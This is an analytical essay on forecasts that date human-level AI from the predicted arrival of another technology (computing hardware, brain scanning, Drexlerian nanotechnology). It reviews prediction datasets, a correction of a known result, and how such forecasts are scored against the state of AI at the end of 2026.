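# Forecasting AI from the predicted arrival of another technology

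## What does it mean to date AI by another technology?

Since the first computers, researchers and writers have tried to predict when machines would match people at thinking. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) opens with the mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 estimate that by 2000 machines would pass for human in his conversation test about 30% of the time. Some forecasters predict the date of AI directly, while others first predict when a different technology will exist, such as a computer of a given speed, a machine that can scan a whole brain, or a factory that works molecule by molecule, and then work out the date of AI from that.

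A deferred forecast dates AI from the predicted arrival of another technology, called its anchor technology, or anchor. Most of these forecasters want to predict when human-level AI will arrive, that is, a machine that can do about the full range of human intellectual work. Recent writers mostly call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), though they do not all mean the same thing by the term.

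### The parts of a deferred forecast

Suppose a forecaster in 2000 notes that the best scanner can map one thousandth of a human brain in a year, and that this figure doubles every two years. Ten doublings would increase it about a thousandfold, so she predicts that by 2020 a scanner will map a whole brain in a year. She thinks engineers could turn such a map into a program that reasons as the brain's owner does, and she expects this to take them ten years. She therefore forecasts human-level AI in 2030.

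Her forecast has three parts. The year 2020 is the date of the anchor, which counts as having arrived when scanning reaches a threshold, here one brain a year. The claim that AI will follow once the scanner exists is the link. The ten years in between are the lag. If the link holds, then

AI date = anchor date + lag

and if it does not, the sum is worth nothing.

These parts rest on different kinds of evidence. Anyone can check the scanner figures and see whether the doubling continues. Nobody can check the link that way before 2020, because it is a claim about what a brain map contains and what engineers could do with one. The threshold depends on the forecaster's theory of AI, though it is easily mistaken for a measurement because it is a number. A map of one region of the brain might be enough, or no map might be. Armstrong and colleagues make the same point about Moore's law, the long-running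 doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. An expert may announce that AI will come when computers reach a certain level, and then use Moore's law to find the year, but the reader still has to take the expert's word that this level will lead to AI.

Forecasts that date AI by another technology tend to omit the lag between that technology's arrival and AI's. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) describe a family of "Moore's law hence AI" predictions in which AI happens when computers reach some key level, often an estimate of the brain's operations per second or of its neurons and synapses. Read literally, such a forecast has a lag of zero, with the software ready on the same day as the hardware. Armstrong and Sotala themselves object to the link between hardware and AI, because the argument works only if the forecaster has shown that AI needs no new insights, and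 they found that step was often missing.

### What follows when the anchor is late

If the scanner arrives in 2035, fifteen years behind schedule, whether AI should also come later depends on the role the scanner plays. We can't infer that role from the sum 2020 + 10.

If nobody can build human-level AI without the scanner, then AI can't arrive before 2035. If the ten years of engineering still have to follow, the new date is 2045, though engineers who have had fifteen extra years to prepare may need fewer than ten. But a necessary anchor only gives an earliest date. Even if the scanner had come on time in 2020, AI could still have been decades away because something else was missing.

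With a sufficient anchor, by contrast, AI is sure to follow within the lag once the scanner exists, but it might also arrive another way. The year 2030 was therefore only the latest date for AI, and the delay moves that date to 2045. The delay doesn't change the earliest date, because a company with no interest in brains might build human-level AI in 2025. A working scanner followed by ten years without AI would be evidence against the link.

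So the plain sum is a best guess only if the anchor is both necessary and sufficient for AI, or if the forecaster has reason to think nothing else will produce AI first. For example, human-level AI quite plausibly needs a fast computer, but a forecaster who dates AI by the arrival of that computer assumes the much stronger claim that a fast computer is enough.

Often the justified claim is weaker than either. The scanner opens one route to AI, which may or may not work. AI arrives by whichever route is quickest, so delaying one route matters only to the extent that it was likely to be the quickest. Say the forecaster puts the chance of AI by 2030 at 40%, and 10 points of that come from cases in which only the scanner route would have produced AI in time. If she learns that the scanner has been delayed by fifteen years and will not come before 2035, she should lower her estimate to 30%, provided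 that the other routes do not depend on the scanner.

Lastly, the anchor may be an early sign of AI that plays no part in producing it. Cheap computing could speed up both AI and brain scanning, which involves processing enormous numbers of images. A scanner that arrives on schedule is then evidence that computing is on schedule. If the scanner is late because computing has stalled, AI will probably be late too, but the AI date should not change if a government delayed the scanner by cutting its budget.

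### How the method differs from its neighbours

The most obvious alternative is to extrapolate AI's own results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives models tasks that people have also done and rates each task by how long the people took. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines as the time people take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. A forecaster can extrapolate that trend to tasks that take people a month or a year without mentioning any other technology. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues similarly from the measured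 speed-up of AI progress at Anthropic, and notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Direct extrapolation also relies on an uncertain link, between test results and the ability people care about. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the difficulty of a task for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. Progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Still, each new model provides a new measurement of AI itself, so a forecaster who has the curve wrong can find out within months. The hypothetical scanner could improve exactly as predicted for twenty years without anyone learning whether its assumed link to AI was real.

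Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, is a borderline case. It is an input to AI rather than a measure of its capabilities, so an AI date derived from the growth of training compute is a deferred forecast, even though the anchor is closely related to AI.

Another kind of forecast is the expert's hunch. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Hassabis knows the field as well as anyone, but an outsider can do little more than decide whether to trust his date. A deferred forecast also contains a hunch, about the link between AI and the other technology, but the reader can find that hunch and argue with it.

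A purely conditional forecast has the form "if A happens, B will happen". Armstrong and Sotala's example, which they class as a plan, is that engineers who scanned somebody's brain and ran a simulation of it would have an AI. This forecast gives no year, so it can't be wrong about timing. It fails only if somebody scans and simulates a brain and no AI results. With a date for the scanner and a lag between the scanner and AI, it would become a deferred forecast.

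### Why forecasters take the detour

For most of the field's history, forecasters could only extrapolate from other technologies, such as chips and scanners, which had measurable trends. Armstrong and Sotala describe AI as a machine that nobody has built or knows how to build, and that may not be possible. An engineer can estimate when a bridge will open from drawings and earlier bridges, but AI had no agreed design. It did have some test results, in chess for example, but they didn't track progress toward a fixed goal. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, recalls that when programs beat people at chess and Go, the field redrew the boundary between machine and human to keep the two apart.

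Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between grind and insight. Grind is progress that comes from hard work and money. People predict it fairly well, at least when they are not running the project themselves. Moore's law is perhaps the purest example, because the efforts of many engineers average out to a steady curve. Insight means new and unexpected ideas, which are harder to predict. Armstrong and Sotala ask how anyone would date a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that was still unproved when they wrote. AI was even harder to date because nobody could say which insights were missing. Dating AI by another technology replaces this question about insight with a question about grind. Whether that is legitimate depends entirely on the link between the two technologies, and Armstrong and Sotala thought that forecasts from whole brain emulation (scanning a brain in enough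 detail to run a working copy of it on a computer) were among the few to justify the link convincingly.

They also proposed testing a trend by asking whether it would have survived if history had gone a little differently. Moore's law does well on this test, which helps explain the appeal of chips, because it seems to depend on little more than a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. That is a good reason to trust an anchor date, but it doesn't support the step from the anchor to AI.

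Forecasters also have a good reason to date AI this way. Research on expert judgement, reviewed by Armstrong and colleagues, finds that experts do badly where feedback is slow or missing, as it is for AI dates, and do better when they can break a problem into pieces. Splitting "when will AI come?" into an anchor date, a link and a lag does this, and gives forecasters at least one piece they can get feedback on. But a reader who sees twenty years of good scanner data may assume that the AI date is as well supported as the scanner date.

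### Scoring a deferred forecast

A forecaster can be right about one part of a forecast and wrong about another, so a fair score rates the anchor, AI and the route separately. The anchor's score is the gap in years between the predicted date and the date the anchor reached its threshold. If the predicted date has passed and the anchor still hasn't reached its threshold, it is late by at least the number of years since that date. AI is scored the same way, using the forecaster's own definition of AI if there is one. The route score records whether AI, or the nearest thing to it so far, came through the anchor in the way the link described. If the forecaster gave a range, the prediction is on time if the event falls within it. A prediction whose date is still in the future stays open.

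In the scanner example, the forecaster expected the scanner in 2020 and human-level AI in 2030. If the scanner works only in 2035, but a company that never studied the brain builds human-level AI in 2030, her AI date is exactly right, though her anchor is fifteen years late and her route is wrong. Judged on the AI date alone, she would look very accurate, and people might wrongly trust her next scanner-based date. If instead the scanner works in 2020 but there is no human-level AI in 2030, she was right about the anchor, so the error is in the link or the lag. Nobody can tell which until AI arrives by that route or people give up on it.

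### Where AI stands at the end of 2026

The strongest models now do research-level mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath problems, according to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026). A stronger internal OpenAI model produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. Models do less well at everyday professional work. When the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, the leaders scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). None of the six models in a later round, which included the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard for an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

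People disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived, partly because they mean different things by the term. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. The AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that there is no generally accepted test. Among the researchers Musser interviewed, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came with the first large language models, because they were general even when they were not very good. Joscha Bach, a pioneer of AGI research, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, sets the standard as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer, and concludes that today's AI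 "almost" meets it.

Definitions also move forecasts by decades. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, which predicts AGI for 2027 without defining it, with an expert panel whose median date is 2050. Under the panel's definition, AGI must beat the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost. The two forecasts come from different people, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

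Some of the disagreement is factual. Developers can train a model heavily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but it is unclear how far the resulting skill carries over to work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the results useful. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, another Anthropic model, could fully automate AI research and development.

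If human-level means about the full range of human intellectual work, these results put AI at the end of 2026 close to human level but still below it. The dispute over the term affects the scoring of only some forecasts. A forecast of human-level AI for 2010 was wrong on every reading, including Agüera y Arcas's. A forecast for the early 2020s is right on his reading but wrong on the strict one, so its AI entry has to record both results.

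## How many AI forecasts have been dated this way?

Nobody appears to have published a count of AI forecasts dated from the predicted arrival of another technology. The main collection of past predictions records what kind of argument each forecaster made, but not which other technology, if any, the date came from. The closest thing to a published figure is "about half", which covers only a short list of forecasts whose authors gave substantial reasons.

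### The 95 dated predictions

The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. They collected 257, made from 1950 onwards. Armstrong and Sotala found that 95 of these gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong noted in *AI timeline predictions* that very few of the 95 predictions named the year by which AI had a 50% chance of existing. He therefore converted each prediction to a single year, using rules he set out in *AI timeline prediction data*. If a forecaster gave a range, he took its midpoint. If a statement summarised the views of several experts, he took the median expert's date. Some people had dated only a lesser machine, such as a childlike AI, or a greater one, such as a superintelligence. He didn't adjust those dates, because there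 were about as many of one kind as of the other. "Within thirty years" can mean a range or a deadline, so he used the surrounding text to decide which was meant. The set includes Armstrong's own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

Armstrong and Sotala also sorted prediction methods into six types. Causal models are used to predict what will happen from its causes, as in physics. Non-causal models extend a trend, such as Moore's law, without explaining it. Someone who takes the outside view gathers similar cases and assumes that AI will follow the same pattern, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil did when he grouped AI with chips and other computing technologies that had improved exponentially. Philosophical arguments either rule AI out or point to problems that somebody must solve first. Expert authority depends on trusting a specialist's judgement. Non-expert authority covers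 journalists, chief executives and specialists speaking outside their own field.

A deferred forecast can fall under several of these at once. Suppose a forecaster expects AI when a computer matches the brain. She might use a non-causal model to date the computer but merely assert that such a computer will be enough for AI, in which case the link rests on her authority. So we can't tell from the method whether a date has an anchor, or which one.

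### An error in the best-known result

The predicted dates varied widely. Experts often differed by fifty years, and seven predictions were for dates after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala found a cluster at about twenty years, with 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones putting AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. By 2012, 15 predictions had already failed, most of them from before the slump in AI research of the 1980s and 1990s. These showed much the same pattern, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions looked just like both the non-expert predictions and the failed ones.

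The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public spreadsheet records whether a prediction used the method "expert authority", but not whether the forecaster was an expert. The method label appears on 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error. Their 33 "non-experts" therefore included specialists who had given arguments, and several people, including Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, were in both groups. The correction doesn't affect the twenty-year cluster, which doesn't depend on the split. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) fall in that range.

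Armstrong and Sotala had accidentally compared dates based on unexplained expert judgement with dates that mostly had some other basis, and the two sets looked much alike. Grace doubts that the similarity means much, because both groups mix experts with non-experts and she thinks it is fairly random whether a person mentions reasons on a given occasion. Kurzweil, for example, gives nearly the same date whether or not he mentions hardware. A count of deferred forecasts based on stated anchors would therefore miss him whenever he left the hardware out. It is also unclear whether forecasters get their dates from the calculation or only add it to a date they already favoured.

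Armstrong later sorted the predictions by field, in an analysis that Grace published with her correction. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. He called the data incredibly sparse, but the difference suggests that a forecaster's background matters.

### The cleaned collection

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, later produced a revised version of the data, the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which has 65 entries. It removed survey results, duplicates, statements that weren't about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. It also removed some entries that seemed to come from a biased search, and added a few that Wang and Potter had missed. These changes had little effect on the predicted dates overall. Under Armstrong's rules, the median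 stayed at 2030, while the mean, which a few extreme dates dominate, went from 2040 to 2046.

AI Impacts also reread each statement without Armstrong's midpoint rule, which can put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although the two speakers probably mean much the same thing. It recorded the year from which each statement implied that AI was more likely than not, and got a median of 2037. On either reading, at least half of the dates fall after 2026, so nobody can score those forecasts yet.

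Six predictions from before 1980 were unusually optimistic. All six put AI closer than the collection's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6% of the time. Apart from these six, forecasters before and after 2000 expected to wait about equally long.

### Counting the anchors

Armstrong and Sotala describe the "Moore's law hence AI" type of prediction but don't say how many of the 95 predictions belong to it. The spreadsheet's method categories wouldn't show the number either, because none of the eight that Grace lists (the six methods plus "restatement" and "unclear") separates predictions based on chips from those based on brain scanners or nanotechnology.

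The figure of about half comes from a different source, AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* (2015). To qualify for this list, a forecast needs both a claim about when human-level AI or something similar will exist and substantial reasoning to support it. Grace (2015), in *How AI timelines are estimated*, reported that about half of the estimates extrapolate hardware, usually to the point where a computer matches the brain. In her outline of a typical calculation, the forecaster

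1. estimates how much computation the brain does,
2. projects the falling cost of computing hardware,
3. finds the year when a brain's worth of hardware becomes cheap, and
4. adds a guess at how much longer the software will take.

The brain's computation is the threshold, the cheap computer is the anchor, and the guess about software is the lag. The forecast date depends a good deal on what counts as "cheap". Forecasters often chose a price so low, such as $1,000, that nobody could doubt someone would build the AI. Grace objected that people would build it just as eagerly for $1 million, and that using the higher price would make the forecast date about fifteen years earlier.

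The list is short enough to check her figure. In the early version, AI Impacts' brief descriptions give computing power, including training compute, as at least part of the reason for the date in 12 of the 21 entries. In the November 2022 version, they do so in 14 of the 24. Both counts probably slightly understate the number of hardware-based forecasts. For example, the description of a 1997 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom doesn't mention the basis for its date, but Armstrong and Sotala cite that paper as a case of dating AI by the brain's operations per second.

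Few forecasts on the list use other anchors. Bostrom mentioned brain emulation alongside hardware trends in 2000, and the philosopher David Chalmers used it in 2010 to argue that AI should be feasible within centuries. None of the descriptions mentions nanotechnology, though some writers did link AI to it.

Only two of the 14 descriptions of hardware-based forecasts include a length for the lag between hardware and AI. In 1988, Waltz expected human-level hardware in 2017 and thought AI might take another twenty years. In 2015, Sutton gave the software an even chance of arriving within a decade of the hardware. The descriptions are only a sentence or two long, so the full works may include estimates of the lag that the descriptions omit.

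We can't assume the same share holds for AI forecasts in general. A list of analyses includes people who calculate a date from the number of neurons in the brain, but leaves out those who only say "about twenty years". Forecasts with an explicit anchor are therefore overrepresented.

### Has compute displaced the other anchors?

Forecasters who publish a calculation mostly anchor it to computing power, and they seem to have done so for decades. In 1970 the statistician I. J. Good took an estimate of about a trillion neurons in the brain, assumed that electronic components would keep shrinking, and arrived at 1993, give or take ten years. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces a line of forecasts from this one to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution.

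The threshold has changed. Earlier forecasters mostly looked for the year when a brain's worth of computing would become cheap, while newer ones look for the year when somebody can afford a large enough training run. Cotra still used biology to estimate how large that run must be. The research group Epoch AI based its "Direct Approach" on how neural networks improve as their training compute grows, instead of a comparison with brains. AI Impacts has added three analyses to its list since 2015, and two of them, Cotra's and one by Daniel Kokotajlo, rest on training compute.

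The most recent broad review is *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the RAND Corporation. It concentrates on expert surveys, crowd forecasts and prediction markets, models built on computing power, and extrapolation of measured trends. Whole brain emulation appears in its history of the field but is not among these methods. Language models wrote most of the draft, which RAND's researchers then checked and revised, and Sarma and colleagues say the review is not systematic. It is decent evidence of which methods are prominent, but not of how many forecasters use each one.

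Of those methods, only the computing models are plainly deferred forecasts. Trend extrapolation includes both training compute, which is an anchor, and the length of tasks that AI can complete, which measures AI itself. The task-length measure dates only from 2025. Now that AI has results worth extrapolating, direct forecasts may replace some of those based on anchors.

The results of surveys and crowd forecasts don't show how forecasters chose their dates. The median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. Some of those forecasters may have relied on compute, and others on test scores or other people's predictions.

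Written explanations could reveal more. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) survey 339 experts every month, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. They analysed 1.7 million words of participants' reasons to give a qualitative overview of why people expect fast or slow progress, and did not set out to count how people arrive at dates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the same project asked in April and May 2026 which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. Even with a full ranking of those factors, we wouldn't know how many forecasts are deferred, since a panelist can think that AGI needs more compute without having derived a year from it.

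Compute has replaced the other anchors in published models, if those models ever used them. There is no good evidence on whether the same is true of the much larger number of people who answer surveys or post predictions online.

### Who publishes a date

People who volunteer a date for AI are not typical of those who have a view on it. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book, people seldom write books to say that nothing exciting will happen for a while. Those who do publish may also have an agenda.

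AI Impacts tested this by comparing survey results with public statements from similar groups of people, in seven pairings. In three, the survey's median date was later, by 7, 11 and 23 years. In another three it fell within the range of the public statements, and in the last it was two years earlier. AI Impacts put the overall difference at around a decade but warned that its groupings were rough. The true gap could be larger, because survey respondents usually give the year when they think AI becomes more likely than not, while a person who says in public that AI will exist by 2060 may expect it well before then.

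The collection also contains a disproportionate number of people who were trying to build human-level AI. Of the 41 people in AI Impacts' breakdown who made predictions from 2000 onwards, 13 were AGI researchers, and their median date was 2033. The median for the 16 other AI researchers was 2051. With fewer AGI researchers, the collection would have had later dates.

There is a similar gap today. When Murphy and colleagues published their first results in November 2025, leaders of the top AI companies were predicting human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029, and most of the panel rejected such early dates. The panel's median date was 2050, assuming that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey put the chance of that at 80%. Company leaders can see unreleased models, so they may know more than outsiders.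 But as Sarma and colleagues point out, the firms predicting the earliest dates are often the ones investing the most, so their spending is not independent support for their forecasts.

Surveys are a useful check on published forecasts, but they have biases too. Sarma and colleagues note that samples of AI researchers may overrepresent people optimistic about the field, and that rewording a question can change the answers substantially. For example, AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

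Forecasts by famous people are also more likely to be remembered. Moravec has two entries on AI Impacts' list of 24 analyses and Bostrom has three, about a fifth of the total between them. A forecast with a famous author and a worked calculation is easy to find decades later, while an obscure engineer's guess tends to disappear, whether or not it was any good. The well-documented deferred forecasts can therefore show us how the method goes wrong, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does.

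## What became of forecasts that tied AI to nanotechnology?

In the 1980s and 1990s, several writers expected nanotechnology to produce AI, or at least to arrive first. They meant specifically the assembler, a molecular machine proposed by the engineer Eric Drexler, which would build objects by placing atoms or molecules exactly where a designer wanted them. Most of the dates people gave for its arrival have passed.

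### Drexler's argument

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler divides technology into two styles. Bulk technology, from flint axes to silicon chips, moves atoms in huge numbers. Molecular technology would handle them individually, as living cells already do when they assemble proteins from genetic instructions. He expected engineers to begin by designing proteins and using them to build tiny robot arms that could handle single molecules.

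In chapter 5 he extends the argument to AI:

1. Assemblers could build nanocomputers, computers with molecular parts, which would be far smaller and faster than silicon ones.
2. Fast hardware doesn't supply the software. Programming a machine to think requires new science, which puts it "beyond firm projection".
3. Molecular machines could, however, map the structure of a brain.
4. Engineers could then build nanocomputers that copied this structure, and the copy would think even if nobody understood how.

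The last two steps replace a scientific discovery with a large engineering job. They make the assembler sufficient for AI but not necessary, since programmers might find the missing science earlier. Adding the time needed for mapping and copying to the assembler's predicted date would therefore give only a latest date for AI. The argument contains no dates.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, suggested a looser link in his foreword to the book. He wrote that once people could assemble tiny parts in bulk, they would have the option of making intelligent machines from trillions of those parts. He didn't claim that this would remove the need to understand intelligence.

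Drexler also expected AI to help develop nanotechnology. According to Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI*, he thought automated design systems would produce molecular machinery too complex for human designers, even if those systems lacked human-level intelligence. AI below human level could therefore speed the arrival of the assembler, which could in turn speed the arrival of human-level AI, so the two dates depend on each other.

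### When was the assembler supposed to arrive?

The 30-year forecast most often attributed to Drexler's book may not be in it, and is too doubtful to score. A blogger writes in *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (2022) that Drexler predicted assemblers within 30 years, which would mean by 2016. But when Drexler asks in his first chapter how far off protein-built robot arms are, he answers only that researchers have taken some steps and much work remains. Hans Moravec, who reviewed the book, took Drexler's estimate to be "under fifty years". The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit founded in 1986 to promote Drexler's vision, recalls a general reluctance to give dates in those years.

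Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter from a 1991 book, gives the principle behind this reluctance. It says "No one knows" when nanotechnology will come, because physics can show how a molecular machine would behave but not how long people will take to build one.

People kept asking, though, and Drexler did give figures. He told a US Senate hearing in 1992 that fifteen years "would not be surprising" for large-scale applications. In 1993, according to Elon University's archive of predictions, he expected computing devices to reach molecular size around 2015, when a million of that day's supercomputers would fit in a pocket. In 1994 he offered two planning figures that he called conservative, 20 years for people counting on the benefits of nanotechnology and 10 for those worried that a competitor would get it first. Because each figure is a cautious assumption for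 a different kind of planner, we can read them as a range but not as a best guess.

In 1995, *Wired* magazine asked five people, including Drexler, when they expected the assembler and the nanocomputer to arrive. Their dates for the assembler ranged from 2000 to 2025, with an average of 2011. Their dates for the nanocomputer ranged from 2010 to 2100, with an average of 2041, or 2026 to 2027 without the single answer of 2100. Drexler predicted the assembler for 2015 and the nanocomputer, which he linked to AI, for 2017.

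The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), which campaigned for policies to control the technology, originally held that molecular manufacturing might arrive by 2010, would likely arrive by 2015, and would almost certainly arrive by 2020. In *Predicting the Future*, Treder (2006) defended the last two dates as having "solid grounds". In *CRN at Five Years Old*, Treder (2008) reported that CRN had pushed its whole schedule back by about five years. In 2005, Ray Kurzweil chose 2025 as the most likely year for advanced nanotechnology to appear.

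| Forecast made | Forecaster | Anchor | Predicted date | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Drexler | Large-scale applications | 2007 | At least 19 years late |
| 1994 | Drexler (planning range) | Nanotechnology | 2004–2014 | At least 12 years late |
| 1995 | *Wired* panel average | Assembler | 2011 | At least 15 years late |
| 1995 | *Wired* panel average | Nanocomputer | 2041 | Open |
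| 1995 | Drexler | Assembler | 2015 | At least 11 years late |
| 1995 | Drexler | Nanocomputer | 2017 | At least 9 years late |
| 2003 | CRN ("likely") | Molecular manufacturing | 2015 | At least 11 years late |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | Advanced nanotechnology | 2025 | At least 1 year late |
| 2008 | CRN ("more plausibly") | Molecular manufacturing | 2015–2020 | At least 6 years late |

Most of these forecasters expected to wait between 10 and 20 years, whatever year they were writing in. Armstrong and Sotala found a similar cluster at about 20 years among AI predictions. In 2018, James Lewis of the Foresight Institute wondered whether nanotechnology would always appear to be about 20 years away. CRN's predicted date had moved later by about a year every year. Treder was still encouraged, because he thought mainstream scientists had meanwhile moved from "never" to around 2030. He took the narrowing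 gap as a sign that uncertainty was falling, though two groups can converge on a date without either having evidence for it.

Nobody could plot progress toward the assembler on a curve, as they could for chips, because it needed inventions that didn't exist yet. Drexler's route therefore replaced one unpredictable invention with another. The shrinking of transistors did follow a measured curve, and in the 1991 book the IBM researcher Patrick Arnett extended it to the atomic scale "at 2020 or so". But according to the same chapter, chip-making methods could play at most a supporting role in molecular nanotechnology, which has to build up from molecules instead of carving down from larger pieces of material. So a forecaster couldn't use Arnett's curve to date the assembler.

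### Racing nanotechnology to AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, also based his AI date on nanotechnology, but he treated it as a deadline. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) argued that nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out humanity and that a smarter-than-human AI was the best hope of preventing this, so the AI had to come first. He set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, for a "seed AI", a program able to improve itself until it surpassed people. He wrote that this was "not the most likely date" for AI but the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies.

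A delay in nanotechnology affects a deadline of this kind differently from a forecast. In Drexler's argument, if the assembler arrives ten years late, the latest date for AI also moves back ten years. In Yudkowsky's, the same delay gives AI researchers ten more years to work, and the expected date of AI need not change. Yudkowsky treated delay as extra time when he wrote that he would be overjoyed to have until 2020.

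*Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical forum post, reproduces two of Yudkowsky's forecasts. In 1999 he gave 2020 as the most realistic estimate for a seed AI to surpass humanity, and expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. On those dates the war would come before the AI, and he put humanity's chance of survival at no more than 30%. By October 2000 the Singularity Institute's best guess for its own AI was between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The new estimate was close to the date by which he had expected the war. The change may have been wishful thinking or, as Yudkowsky said, the result of a better understanding of how to design a seed AI. We can't tell which from the dates. He has since disavowed what he wrote in 2001 or earlier.

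Yudkowsky's fallback plan, in case nanotechnology arrived before AI, was a proper deferred forecast without a year. Programmers would design a "brute-force" AI in advance, and it would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through far more possibilities on nanocomputers. He expected the lag between nanotechnology and superhuman AI to be as long as it took to develop nanocomputers, "or only slightly longer". He thought that would be short, since nanocomputers might be among the first applications of nanotechnology. Drexler's answers in *Wired* also imply a short gap of two years, while the panel's averages imply thirty. Two people who agreed on when assemblers would arrive, and that AI would follow from them, could therefore have differed by nearly three decades on when to expect AI.

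Others predicted only the order in which the technologies would arrive. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, thought engineers would probably build basic replicators, machines that can copy themselves, "long before an AI can be built". In their comparison, a medical nanorobot might need between a thousand and a billion operations per second, while a human-equivalent AI would need perhaps 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They also pointed to evolution, which produced the first replicators within about 0.8 billion years of the Earth's formation and then took at least another 3.5 billion to produce human intelligence.

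Those figures compare the complexity of the finished machines, but the arrival date depends on how hard it is to build the first one. A replicator may need only a short list of instructions and still be beyond anyone's ability to build. Programmers could test an AI design on any available computer, but no factory could make the parts for a nanorobot.

CRN was also more confident about predicting nanotechnology than AI. In an article on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, it declined to say how soon, if ever, AI would match human thought, because its staff were not experts on the subject. They wrote that they were experts on advanced nanotechnology and felt safe in predicting that. Twenty years later, advanced nanotechnology still hasn't arrived.

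### Where the two technologies stand

Even the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, saw no sign in 2018 that anyone was close to perfecting a general-purpose molecular manufacturing device, though it did see promising progress toward early, very limited prototypes. Work continues, and Freitas now heads a company called Nanofactory Corporation, but no assembler exists as of the end of 2026. In *Nanotechnology* (1995), an online notebook updated in July 2026, an early admirer of Drexler's book writes that molecular technology exists and keeps improving, but has "very much not developed along Drexlerian lines".

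Keiper (2003), in *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, complained that scientists used "nanotechnology" for two distinct fields, one likely to improve existing products and the other potentially able to remake the world. The first is real, and today's chips have parts measured in nanometres. But Drexler's route to AI needed machines that could map a brain molecule by molecule, which finer chips don't do. Counting those chips as the arrival of nanotechnology when scoring his forecast would change its anchor after the fact.

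AI researchers got their present results by training neural networks on huge amounts of text and other data, using silicon chips. In Drexler's terms, these chips are bulk technology, which he expected assemblers to replace. He was right that engineers might create a thinking machine without understanding thought, but he expected them to copy an existing mind. Instead, without mapping a human brain, they found that a network could acquire many of the same abilities through training.

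Yudkowsky was also wrong about how AI would be built. He rejected the idea that it needed only a few simple principles and a lot of hardware, and planned for a huge amount of original, brilliant programming. His fallback was brute force, which he thought worth trying only if nanocomputers arrived first. That was closer to what happened, although modern AI learns from data as well as searching.

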